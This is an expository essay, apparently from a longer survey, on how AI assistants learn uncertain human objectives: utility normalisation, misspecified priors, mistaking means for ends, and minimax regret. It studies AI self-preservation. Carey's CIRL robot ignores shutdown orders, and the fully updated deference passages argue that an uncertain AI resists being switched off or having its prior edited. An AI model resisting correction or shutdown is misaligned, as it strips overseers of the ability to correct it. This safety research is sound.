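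A simple fix, which MacAskill and colleagues attribute to Ted Lockhart, treats the best available option as equally good under every theory and the worst as equally bad. In the booking example, this means rescaling each utility function so that its payoffs run from 0 to 10. Tripling U2 then makes no difference, because the rescaling undoes it.

The drawback is that the scale now depends on which options are available. Suppose the assistant could also book a trip that costs as much as the quick one and takes two days. It is worth 0 under U1 and −20 under U2, so nobody would choose it. But it widens the range of U2 from 10 to 30, so normalisation shrinks every difference under U2 to a third of its former size. At p = 0.8, asking averaged 9 and a1 averaged 8 before the trip was added. Afterwards, a1 beats asking by 0.2, so the assistant chooses a1 instead of asking.

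An analyst could avoid this by setting each candidate's range over all conceivable options instead of the available ones. That requires every candidate to have a best and a worst conceivable outcome, and it makes the extremes matter even more. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer. She gives 1% credence to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong, and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. Giving both theories the same range makes the lie as bad as that outcome, so Sophie must tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%.

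### Giving every candidate the same variance

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of an option's value from the mean. They start from the idea that theories which can't be compared should have equal influence on the decision. A theory that values all options equally has no influence. If each theory is a point with one coordinate for each option, its influence can be measured by its distance from the nearest such theory. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories have equal influence when they have the same variance. The absolutist theory puts nearly all actions at one of two extremes, so its variance is large for its range, and the normalisation shrinks its values accordingly.

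When there is only one state, computing the STARC distance between rewards also equalises their variance. This is harmless for STARC because the distance is meant to ignore scale, but an average over candidate objectives requires the scale that the normalisation removes.

Equalising the variance doesn't stop irrelevant options from affecting the assistant's choice either. With the two-day trip on the list and p = 0.8, a1 still beats asking by about 0.1. The method also requires choosing how much weight each option gets in the variance. If the assistant counts each listing equally and the quick trip appears twice, once for each of two identical trains, the influence of U2 rises by about 13%. Equalising the ranges avoids this problem, since duplicate listings don't change a range.

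Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tried the idea on agents that make a sequence of decisions. An agent could simply maximise the credence-weighted sum of the theories' rewards, but recording one theory's rewards in millionths of a unit would multiply its influence by a million. They instead calculated, for each theory, how good each action is given the agent's policy, and divided by the standard deviation of these values. They averaged the variance over the states the agent visits, so a theory can still have more influence in states where its values differ more between actions.

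This makes the scale depend on the policy, which depends on the scale. The variances stabilised in Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, but the two researchers also constructed a task in which the variances can't stabilise. They compared the method with one in which each theory gets an equal budget of votes to use over time. That second method can rule out any action that isn't best under at least one theory. In the booking example, the assistant might never be able to ask, since asking is the second-best action under both objectives.

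Using only the rankings and discarding the sizes ignores how much is at stake. With four options, the Borda rule gives each theory's favourite 3 points, the next 2, then 1 and 0. Asking always gets 2 points on average, a1 gets 3p and a2 gets 3(1 − p), so asking wins only when p is between 1/3 and 2/3. At p = 0.8 the assistant books the cheap trip without asking, even though asking loses a tenth of what is at stake under either objective. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule for theories that provide only a ranking, but reject it for theories that contain more information.

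All these methods have a more basic weakness when the candidates are objectives that one person might have. A traveller who slightly prefers quick trips and one who would be miserable on a slow coach can rank trips the same way, and equalising the range or variance gives their objectives the same influence. MacAskill and colleagues defend equal influence only where there is no fact about how two theories compare. There often seems to be such a fact about a traveller's possible objectives, and the normalisation discards it.

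### Anchoring on money or another common outcome

The analyst can also look for something that matters equally under every candidate, instead of equalising a statistic. Dekel and colleagues sketch this idea with a diner who doesn't know what food she will want but knows how she will value money. In their example, her utility is the sum of a part for food, which varies with her taste, and a part for money, which doesn't. Money then provides a common unit, and her choices determine the probability of each taste. Dekel and colleagues leave for later work the conditions under which people's choices have this form.

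Anchoring on money works badly in the booking example, because money presumably matters more to a traveller who wants the cheapest trip. Anchoring on time isn't obviously better, and the two methods can lead to different choices. Suppose an hour is worth either £10 or £40 to a traveller, with equal probability, and a faster train saves an hour for an extra £20. If a pound is equally valuable in both cases, the hour is worth £25 on average, so the assistant should pay. If an hour is equally valuable in both cases, a pound is worth either 1/10 or 1/40 of an hour, with an average of 1/16. The extra £20 is then worth 1.25 hours on average, which is more than the hour saved, so the assistant shouldn't pay.

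Philosophers have run into the same difficulty in comparing utilitarianism, which adds up well-being, with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to gains for the worse-off. Both consider saving two identical lives twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving a life seems a natural way to put them on a common scale, but it gives inconsistent exchange rates. MacAskill and colleagues show this by measuring well-being in years of life and letting the prioritarian take the square root. If a drug gives nine more years to someone who has lived 16, the utilitarian gain is 9 and the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1. If she has lived 64 years, the utilitarian gain is still 9, but the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54. Equating the two gains makes one prioritarian unit worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

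Choosing a single anchor avoids the contradiction but can settle the decision in advance. Total utilitarianism values the sum of people's well-being, and average utilitarianism values the mean. If an analyst scales the two views to agree about a world with one person, the total view dominates almost every decision in a world of billions, because its stakes grow with the population. If the analyst instead scales them to agree about a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view dominates.

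For a value learner, an anchor is most convincing when there is independent evidence that it matters equally under each candidate objective. Averaging different patients' answers in a utility survey, such as the one Chajewska and Koller used, likewise requires assuming that the anchor matters equally to each patient.

### Reading scale from mistakes

People who care more about a choice may make fewer mistakes, but a learner can infer the scale of their utilities from how consistently they choose only if it knows how reliable they are. In the Boltzmann model, the log-odds of choosing the better of two options equal the person's reliability, β, times the difference in utility. If a traveller picks the quick trip over the cheap one about 88% of the time, the log-odds are about 2, which fits a utility difference of 10 with β = 0.2 or a difference of 30 with β of about 0.067.

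More data gives a more precise estimate of the product of reliability and scale, but doesn't separate the two. To infer the scale, the learner has to assume a value of β, or at least that β is the same under every candidate objective. This assumption is easy to overlook because it looks like part of the behaviour model. A learner that fixes β at 0.2 treats U2 and 3·U2 as different hypotheses and will choose between them, with growing confidence, based on the traveller's mistakes.

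People can choose inconsistently for reasons other than not caring. The patients in Chajewska and Koller's setting became less consistent as they tired. The outcome of a pregnancy presumably mattered as much to them at the end of an interview as at the start, but a learner with a fixed β would infer that it mattered less.

If β is the same for all of a person's choices, their mistakes still reveal the relative sizes of differences in value within a single objective, because β cancels from their ratio. Comparing two objectives also requires assuming that the person would be equally reliable with either one.

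### Can one do without whole theories?

The trouble seems to come from comparing one complete theory with another, so one response is to stop using theories. In *Normative Uncertainty without Theories*, Carr (2020) proposes dividing credence among narrower hypotheses about value and maximising expected value over those. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, argues that this doesn't solve the problem of justifying value comparisons, because that problem isn't specific to theories, but it does find a way to put Carr's method into practice.

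Narrower hypotheses don't remove the problem by themselves. "An hour is worth £10" and "an hour is worth £40" are easy to understand, and neither is a complete objective, but their average still depends on whether the pound or the hour stays fixed. Narrower hypotheses may make it easier to see which comparison someone is relying on and to find evidence for it, but the comparison still needs a justification.

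### Why fixing the true objective helps with rankings

If an analyst fixes U2 as the true objective, tripling it triples every payoff and every regret. Asking then has a regret of 3 instead of 1, and hedging 12 instead of 4, so asking is still better. Changing the scale of a single objective doesn't change how learners rank under it, because every number in the comparison changes by the same factor.

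The scales of the utilities also don't matter when the analyst repeats the comparison separately for each possible objective. Asking beats hedging under both U1 and U2, whatever their scales. For the same reason, scale doesn't affect the tolerance condition for ambiguity classes when it concerns optimal policies or the order of policies. Nor does it affect a proof that average regret shrinks to zero under every fixed objective, since regret multiplied by a constant still shrinks to zero.

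The same problem arises even without a prior when the analyst compares regret under one objective with regret under another, as in calculating worst-case regret.

| Action | Worst-case regret with U2 | Worst-case regret with 3·U2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 10 | 30 |
| a2 | 10 | 10 |
| hedge | 4 | 12 |
| ask first | 1 | 3 |

Hedging has a lower worst-case regret than a2 with the original payoffs but a higher one after the tripling. Asking is still the best of the four, but always booking the quick trip would beat it if the analyst multiplied U2 by more than 10. A promise that regret will be at most 2 "whichever objective is true" has the same weakness, since its meaning depends on the scale of each objective. Proportional regret removes the scale by dividing by the best achievable payoff, but the result then depends on each objective's zero point.

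Some conclusions about uncertain learners don't depend on the scale. In the off-switch game, rescaling the candidates can't make it a mistake for an uncertain robot to wait for a rational human, because the human makes the better choice under each candidate. But the scale does affect how many mistakes the robot should tolerate. In the earlier ticket example, the assistant should wait as long as the traveller errs less than about 31% of the time. If a bad ticket is worth −6 instead of −2, buying at once is no longer worthwhile, and the limit rises to about 43%.

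## What happens when the prior or the set of candidates is wrong?

Putting the candidates on a common scale doesn't help if none of them matches what the traveller wants. A learner can also have the right candidates but misread the evidence about them. Both are forms of misspecification, a mismatch between reality and the learner's prior, candidate set or behaviour model. Misspecification harms the person no matter how an analyst scores the learner, but some scoring methods make the harm much easier to miss.

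### A prior that rules out the truth

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a small game to test whether an uncertain robot still follows instructions when its programmers have made a mistake. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ and recommends an action. The robot treats the recommendation as evidence about θ, assuming the human recommends the better action at least 99% of the time.

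In 10% of games, a sign error makes the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. This is never below 2, so the robot takes the risky action regardless of the recommendation. In half of these games, or 5% of all games, θ is 1 and the true payoff is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No other game has a payoff above 2, so the remaining 95% can add at most 1.9, and the average is negative whatever the human does.

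Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has taken the risky action but before the payoff. The faulty robot ignores this order too, because it expects at least 2 from carrying on. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. This yields 1 when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average.

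Hard-coding works only if the robot can't avoid the situation in which the human can shut it down. If it can, the faulty robot does so, and the average is negative again. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down as well, so the game is worth nothing. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on works if avoiding the situation slightly lowers its reward, but fails if doing so slightly raises it. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole prior and reward function being right.

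Carey says a wrong prior would cause the same trouble, but he doesn't work through the case. Suppose a robot has the right formula but gives θ = 1 a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by a likelihood, so no recommendation can raise it. The robot expects 2 from the risky action, takes it, and ignores the order to shut down. If 10% of robots have this prior, the payoffs are the same as with the sign error.

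A small positive prior is much less dangerous here. Suppose the robot assumes that the human picks a recommendation at random 1% of the time and otherwise recommends the better action. A recommendation of the safe action is 199 times as likely if θ is 1 as if θ is 0. The robot complies once its probability for θ = 1 exceeds 1/52, so one recommendation is enough to make it comply if its prior is above about one in 10,000. With a prior of one in a million, it needs two independent recommendations.

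This correction needs evidence that strongly favours the truth. In the block-building example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the human's best move only doubled the odds on the true shape. More generally, if the human never errs and picks at random among optimal actions, an action that is optimal for both the true goal and a rival multiplies the odds on the true goal by m/k, where k actions are optimal for the true goal and m are optimal for the rival. The odds therefore stay the same when m equals k.

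An analyst who evaluates the robot using the robot's own prior will miss the failure. That prior gives θ = 1 probability zero, so the robot appears to earn 2 in every game, the most anyone could earn. An analyst who fixes θ = 1 sees the loss of 50 immediately. Carey also averages over a prior, but still finds the problem because that prior is wider than the robot's and includes the possibility that the robot is faulty.

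Conditional analysis also fails to reveal a missing objective when both the analyst and the learner leave it out. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) points out that people may attach rewards to situations as they describe them, so a learner has to work out the relevant description as well as the rewards. Suppose a trip is worth 10 to a traveller if it differs from her last one and 0 if it repeats it, so she alternates between coach and train. An assistant whose candidate objectives value each kind of trip regardless of the previous one will conclude that she likes the two equally. It may then book the coach every time, and more records of her choices only make it more confident. Checking the assistant against every objective on its list won't reveal the error, because her objective isn't on the list.

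### Why simplicity does not pick out the true objective

As a precaution, a learner can give some probability to every objective that a computer program could describe, and more to the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this doesn't work when the learner also has to infer how a person turns wishes into actions. They call that process a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Behaviour reveals the policy, so any pair of planner and reward function that produces this policy fits the data.

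Suppose a traveller takes the coach in every city she visits. At least three explanations fit:

- She likes coaches best and picks what she likes best.
- She likes coaches least and picks what she likes least.
- She doesn't care how she travels and takes coaches out of habit.

All three also predict a coach in the next city. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguity in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which a learner can reduce by watching the person in several environments. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. Their one-line proof uses the planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy.

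Most people would dismiss the second and third explanations as contrived, and a preference for simplicity seems a good way to express this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. If a program outputs a planner and reward that fit the behaviour, including the true pair, it needs only a few more lines to run the planner on the reward and obtain the policy. A few lines after that can build a degenerate pair from the policy, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The degenerate pair is therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

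The same reasoning applies to the opposite of the true reward. Putting one minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. A simplicity prior may still slightly favour the true pair over this negated one, since two minus signs take some space, but it is unlikely to favour the true pair over the degenerate ones. A common simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so if the true pair is 1,000 bits longer than a degenerate one, the odds against it are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, and observing more behaviour will not change them.

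The claim that the true pair is that much longer is a conjecture, and the arguments for it are mostly qualitative. A full account of someone's planner would have to quantify all their biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that any sensible explanation contains information that the behaviour doesn't. A critic could answer that complexity depends on the programming language, and that in some languages the true pair has the shortest program. But choosing such a language on purpose would require already knowing the true pair.

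Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that it can't get from observation alone. It needs a prior over planners as well as a prior over rewards, because the probability of some behaviour given a reward is an average over planners. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they presumably share assumptions of this sort.

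The difficulty remains when the analyst fixes the true objective. If any planner is possible, all reward functions belong to one ambiguity class, so the data are too ambiguous to solve any task whose answer depends on the reward. The favourable results for Boltzmann-rational people hold for every true reward only because the analyst has also fixed the planner.

### Which errors in the behaviour model matter?

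The usual planners are known to be inaccurate. Skalse and Abate note that most algorithms assume people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, whereas behavioural research suggests that people's discount rate changes with the delay and that they often care about risk. Skalse and Abate therefore ask whether a mostly accurate behaviour model leads to a mostly accurate inferred reward, and derive exact conditions for the errors to which each standard model is robust.

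If a learner misjudges the reliability β of a Boltzmann-rational person, its ranking of policies in the same environment does not change. For example, if it assumes β is 0.2 when the true value is 0.1, it infers differences in value half as large as the true ones, which keeps the policies in the same order.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can lead an assistant to choose the worse option. Suppose a coach from home is worth 6 to a traveller, and a train is worth 10 but leaves from a station one step away. Her discount factor is 0.9, so from home the train is worth 9. An assistant that assumes a factor of 0.5, and knows that reaching the station is worth nothing in itself, infers from her choices that the train is worth 18, because 0.5 × 18 = 9. At home the two errors cancel. In a town where the station is two steps away, the assistant values the train at 0.25 × 18 = 4.5 and books the coach,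 which is worth 6. The train is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to her, so she loses 2.1.

An analyst who fixes the traveller's objective will find this error only by simulating a traveller with a factor of 0.9. If the simulated traveller uses the assistant's own behaviour model, the assistant will pass the test under every objective, so averaging over objectives with a prior wouldn't reveal the error either.

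More realistic models should reduce such errors. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behaviour models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved. They also cite a 2019 attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn the behaviour model from data, which ran into considerable practical difficulties. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes a different assumption, that the person already knows how to get what they want. A newcomer to a city may take a long route because she hasn't found the short one, and an assistant that assumes she is competent could infer that she likes the scenery. The paper looks for guarantees on predicting the reward behind such behaviour, but still assumes a fixed true reward.

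### Misjudging which options a person had

A learner can understand how people choose and still be wrong about which options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and higher prices.

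Freedman and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong set of options in four simulated grids, each 20 squares by 20, containing a goal and patches of lava. A simulated human picked the best path from a limited set. The robot assumed a different set, updated a uniform prior over reward functions that included the true one, and acted on the mean of its posterior. For each kind of error, they drew six random pairs of sets per grid, for 24 tests. They used the true reward to measure regret relative to a robot given the human's actual set, so regret is negative when the robot with the wrong set does better.

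The table shows the results. The best option is the best path in either set.

| Class | Could the human choose the best option? | Options the robot assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | All the real ones and others | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Some of the real ones and others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | All the real ones and others | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Some of the real ones and others | 2.059 |

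The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors made no difference to what the robot did. In class B3 a few tests went very badly, with a maximum regret of 24.7. The standard deviation was about 6.4, which gives the mean of 2.059 a standard error of about 1.3. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that B3 can be disastrous than it is of B3's average regret.

A traveller's choice can show what goes wrong in B3. Suppose she prefers the train, then a taxi, then the coach, then a flight. The train is sold out and there are no taxis, so she takes the coach to avoid flying. If the assistant thinks her options were the train, a taxi and the coach, it concludes that her preferences are close to the reverse of what they are, because she picked the worst of the three. If it also knew about the flight, as in B2, the coach would not be the worst option on its list, and her choice would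 still give it some correct information.

The results for A1 and A2 are exact mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove that this follows from a symmetry. Suppose the human would choose the same thing from either set, and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair with the human's and the robot's sets swapped. Swapping the sets reverses the sign of the regret, so the expected regret is zero. This average is over possible errors about the options, not over objectives. It does little to help someone whose robot makes a harmful error, because the offsetting benefits go to other people.

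Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume too many options rather than too few, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This advice has limits, because a robot that followed it still had a regret of 0.666 in their test of a more realistic bias. In this test, a fifth grid, the human considered only paths that ended at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests an ending. The robot thought she had also considered, and rejected, a path that avoided the lava without reaching the goal.

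In all these tests, the robot's prior gave the true reward positive probability. That protects a learner only if the evidence moves the posterior toward the true reward, and a wrong behaviour model can prevent this.

### Mistaking a means for an end

People often choose something for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, it should cook them more often. If she eats them for her health and prefers the taste of ice cream, it should look for a healthier ice cream. An assistant that gets this wrong confuses reward, which is what a state is worth in itself, with value, which also counts the rewards a person expects to follow.

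They use an environment with three states to show how much damage this can do. An agent waits in a common state, where its reward is 0. At each step it can try to leave, and it succeeds with probability ε. It then enters an intermediate state, where its reward is −1. It can stay there for any number of steps or move on to a goal, where its reward is M, and then return to the common state.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. If the learner has inferred a reward of 1.3 for the intermediate state instead of −1, then by the inferred reward a cycle earns (20 + 1.3)/17, or about 1.25 per step, while staying earns 1.3. The agent therefore stays, and earns −1 per step by the true reward.

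Marklund and colleagues say that an inferred reward conflates reward and value to degree w if, apart from scale and an added constant, it equals

(1 − w) × reward + w × value.

In the example, any w above about 13% traps the agent. If the goal is worth 1,000 and the agent waits 1,000 steps on average, a w of about 0.2% is enough. The paper proves more generally that, for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the agent ends up with −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

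Potential shaping can add a similar bonus harmlessly because it subtracts the bonus when the agent leaves. A conflated reward doesn't subtract it, so the agent can keep collecting the bonus by staying where it is.

A standard method of learning rewards from comparisons can produce complete conflation. The method assumes that people compare two short clips of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider how promising the situation is at the end of each clip. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learnt reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, the agent then gets stuck whenever M is more than about 1.08.

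Something similar has happened in practice. Van Roy describes a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which an agent learnt to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from comparisons made by people. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the agent climbed the ladder and stayed at the top.

The result on learning from comparisons applies to any environment with finitely many states, but the proofs that the agent gets stuck cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect that rewards learnt in practice won't fit their definition of conflation exactly. They think the danger is greatest where highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and a valuable but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. A remedy is to model people as responding to both reward and value, and to learn both from their choices. The model may need to be very accurate, because even a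 little conflation can cause harm.

These results describe what a learner would do, conditional on a fixed true reward. They still hold under a prior over rewards if the prior gives the value function some probability. With enough data, a learner with the wrong behaviour model will favour the value function over the true reward, whatever the prior odds between them.

### When the learner has nothing left to ask

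In the off-switch game, uncertainty gives a robot a reason to let a human decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers what happens when the robot can get the same information without giving up control. Suppose an AI system thinks that U1, U2 or U3 might be the true objective. It begins to pursue U1, sees its programmers move towards the off switch, and concludes that U1 is wrong, which leaves U2 and U3 equally likely. If it switches itself off, people will pursue the true objective on their own.

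The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and are the same whether U2 or U3 is true.

| What the system does | Payoff by the true objective |
|---|---|
| Compromises between U2 and U3 | 4 |
| Switches off and leaves it to people | 6 |
| Avoids being switched off, learns which is true, then pursues it | 10 |

With only the first two options, the system switches itself off because people know which objective to pursue and it doesn't, even though it could achieve more than they could if it knew. The third option removes people's advantage. The system now has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could learn what people want.

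The system has a reason to defer only if it believes that what people do depends on the true objective, and in that case it can learn by watching them. Making people's behaviour uninformative to stop the system from learning would therefore also remove its reason to defer. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve doesn't help either, because the system then acts on the average of the remaining candidates.

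Resistance would be harmless if the system were sure to end up with the right objective. Arbital argues that for any prior anyone knows how to write down, the objective the system reaches after seeing all the evidence is probably far from what people want. People would then try to correct the system, and it would calculate that they were making a mistake. A capable enough system could also predict which objective it will reach and resist correction in advance, including any attempt to edit its prior. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an imaginary AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, but that gives it no reason to reconsider making paperclips.

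Defenders of uncertain objectives reply that this argument is about a bad prior. If the true objective is one of the candidates and the system's beliefs are accurate, then its prediction that it will achieve 10 where people would achieve 6 is correct by the people's own objective, and switching it off would leave them 4 worse off. The system stops deferring only because deference is no longer useful. It might still be wrong because of a bug, but a bug can defeat almost any safety proposal. It might also be wrong because developers select systems for effective action more than for accurate beliefs, which is a serious but separate worry.

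This reply is correct about the source of the error, but it doesn't address the case that critics care about most. They doubt that anyone can write a good enough prior and behaviour model, so they want an AI system to accept correction as a safeguard. Uncertainty about the objective doesn't provide that safeguard once there is no more evidence to learn from. Designers would still need a learning method that reaches the right answer with unlimited data. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that giving the true objective some probability isn't sufficient, because a prior can include the truth and still favour a degenerate explanation that fits the data equally well.

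Part of the disagreement is about timing. A commenter in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepts that uncertainty matters only while there is something left to learn, but doesn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling. Uncertainty could stay useful for a long time if AI systems remain far from learning all they can, or if cognitive science improves models of human behaviour as fast as AI advances. Neither assumption seems safe for a system that can foresee what it will later conclude.

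Whether resisting shutdown looks like a failure depends on how the analyst averages over possible objectives. Under the system's own prior, resisting is worth 10 and switching off is worth 6, so resisting is the best policy. The analyst might add a possibility the system left out, in which the system's final objective leads to a payoff of −50 while people on their own would still achieve 6. If this possibility has probability q, resisting is worth 10 − 60q, and switching off is better when q is more than about 7%. The analyst can also see the loss directly by treating the omitted objective as the true one, but has to think of that objective first.

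### When there is no fixed objective to learn

So far this section has assumed that there is a true objective, which the learner can miss. In its argument, Arbital treats what people want as an idealised utility function, which it describes as a simplification. Armstrong, in *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*, argues that this simplification can be dangerous. On his view, people have partial models of the world, with clear preferences in each. Their stated preferences make sense in familiar situations and become unreliable outside them. He thinks a true reward function has to be synthesised from these partial models and preferences.

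He illustrates the danger with an AI that asks someone what they really want. The person says money, and confirms it when the AI asks whether they are sure. If the AI assumes that people know their true reward function, it will maximise money. If it assumes that people have only partial preferences, it will also ask about situations in which money doesn't bring the things people associate with it, such as being rich but despised and unable to buy anything.

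The best reply is that a learner with a better behaviour model can ask those questions while still assuming a fixed true objective. Van Roy makes a similar point about King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie that was uncertain about the king's reward function could have asked whether he meant even food. The genie only has to assume that people's answers are reliable about ordinary situations and much less reliable about extreme ones. A general "yes, I'm sure" is then weak evidence about food, so it is still worth asking about food specifically. Armstrong accepts that assuming a known objective is harmless in many circumstances.

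This reply deals with the conversation about money, but not with preferences that depend on how someone asks about them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. Suppose a traveller settles on wanting the cheapest trip if she thinks about prices first, and the quickest if she thinks about delays first. Her answer is sincere either way. An assistant will become confident in U1 if it asks about prices first and in U2 if it asks about delays first, but in neither case will it have discovered a preference she already had.

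If there is no true objective, conditional analysis has nothing to hold fixed, so regret is undefined. Averaging over a prior has the same problem, because a prior also assumes that a true objective exists. An analyst can make both methods work again by specifying a procedure, such as a set of questions in a set order, and defining the true objective as whatever the procedure would produce. The results then depend on that procedure, and someone has to defend the choice. Some conclusions hold under any reasonable procedure. For example, a trip that costs as much as the quick one but takes two days is a bad booking for this traveller, whichever question she hears first.

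## Can worst-case regret replace a prior?

An analyst who doubts every available prior can use minimax regret instead of averaging over objectives. This rule finds each policy's largest regret over the candidate objectives and picks the policy for which it is smallest. In the booking example, whatever the value of p, the assistant should ask, which has a maximum regret of 1, or hedge if it can't ask, which has a maximum regret of 4.

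### Why the rule uses regret and not payoff

A simpler rule, maximin, picks the policy with the highest worst-case payoff. Suppose the assistant also considers U3, the objective of a traveller who is ill and dreads any journey. Under U3, either trip is worth −20, the compromise −18, and asking first −21. Every policy now has its lowest payoff under U3, so maximin chooses the compromise, and U1 and U2 don't affect the choice. The worst-case regret is 10 for either trip, 4 for the compromise and 3 for asking, so minimax regret still favours asking. U3 has little influence on minimax regret because the choice of policy makes little difference to that traveller.

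Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer regret because it counts a policy as doing badly under a given reward only if some other policy would have done better. They trace the rule of minimizing worst-case regret to Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

They use worst-case regret for people who can't state their rewards precisely. The system starts with upper and lower bounds on the reward for each action in each state. These bounds can come from an expert, earlier answers or observed behaviour. The system then finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all rewards within the bounds. If that regret is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, whichever of those rewards is true. If δ is too large, the system asks a yes-or-no question of the form "is this reward at least b?" and calculates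 again.

Suppose a train is worth between 0 and 10 to a traveller, and a coach between 4 and 6. An assistant that must commit to one of them could lose up to 6 either way. It asks whether the train is worth at least 5. If it then books the train on a yes and the coach on a no, it can lose at most 1. Asking whether the coach is worth at least 5 would only have reduced the possible loss from 6 to 5. Regan and Boutilier use the minimax solution to find the more useful questions, and report that a system can often find a good or even optimal policy while its knowledge of the rewards is still very imprecise. The method relies on people answering questions about the reward itself. Regan and Boutilier note that people may confuse this with long-term value, and leave that problem open.

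More recently, Lazzati and Metelli have applied worst-case reasoning to cases where several rewards fit the feedback and the true one can't be identified. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower task of assessing which of two policies a person prefers. It optimises for the worst reward that fits the feedback, and they prove bounds on how much data and computation it needs.

### The prior that makes the learner's task hardest

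An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so a policy's Bayesian regret under any prior is at most its worst-case regret. The two are equal if the prior puts all its probability on the objective under which the policy's regret is highest.

The connection is closer when the prior comes first and the learner responds to it. In the booking example, the lowest Bayesian regret available at a given p is the smallest of 10(1 − p), 10p, 4 and 1. Its maximum is 1, reached at every p from 0.1 to 0.9, and this equals the minimax regret. Statisticians call a prior least favourable if it maximises the lowest Bayesian regret the learner can achieve. Without the option of asking, the maximum is 4, which is the worst-case regret of hedging, and the least favourable priors are those with p from 0.4 to 0.6.

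The numbers match because of the minimax theorem from game theory. If there are finitely many objectives and policies, and the learner may choose among policies at random, then the smallest achievable worst-case regret equals the smallest achievable Bayesian regret under the least favorable prior. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* proves this for an agent facing finitely many possible environments, with finite states, actions and time. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to infinitely many environments, provided that regret is bounded and varies continuously with the unknown quantities, and that their possible values form a compact set (for ordinary lists of numbers, a closed and bounded set).

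In both papers, the agent knows its objective but is uncertain about the environment. The argument also applies to a finite list of candidate objectives, because a policy's Bayesian regret is still a weighted sum of its regrets under each one.

The learner must be able to randomise, because otherwise its lowest worst-case regret can exceed the highest Bayesian regret that any prior forces. Suppose the assistant can neither ask nor hedge. At p = 0.5, booking either trip has a Bayesian regret of 5, and no other prior forces a higher one. But each trip has a worst-case regret of 10. Only a fair coin flip between them lowers the worst case to 5, since its expected regret is 5 under both objectives.

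*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* warns that, in this case, a policy that is best under the least favourable prior need not be the minimax policy. The warning applies to an algorithm by Eysenbach and colleagues, which searches for the least favourable prior and then returns a policy that is best under it. The algorithm works when that policy's worst-case regret is no higher than its average regret under the prior. In the coin-flip example, it could return the cheap trip, which has an average regret of 5 and a worst-case regret of 10.

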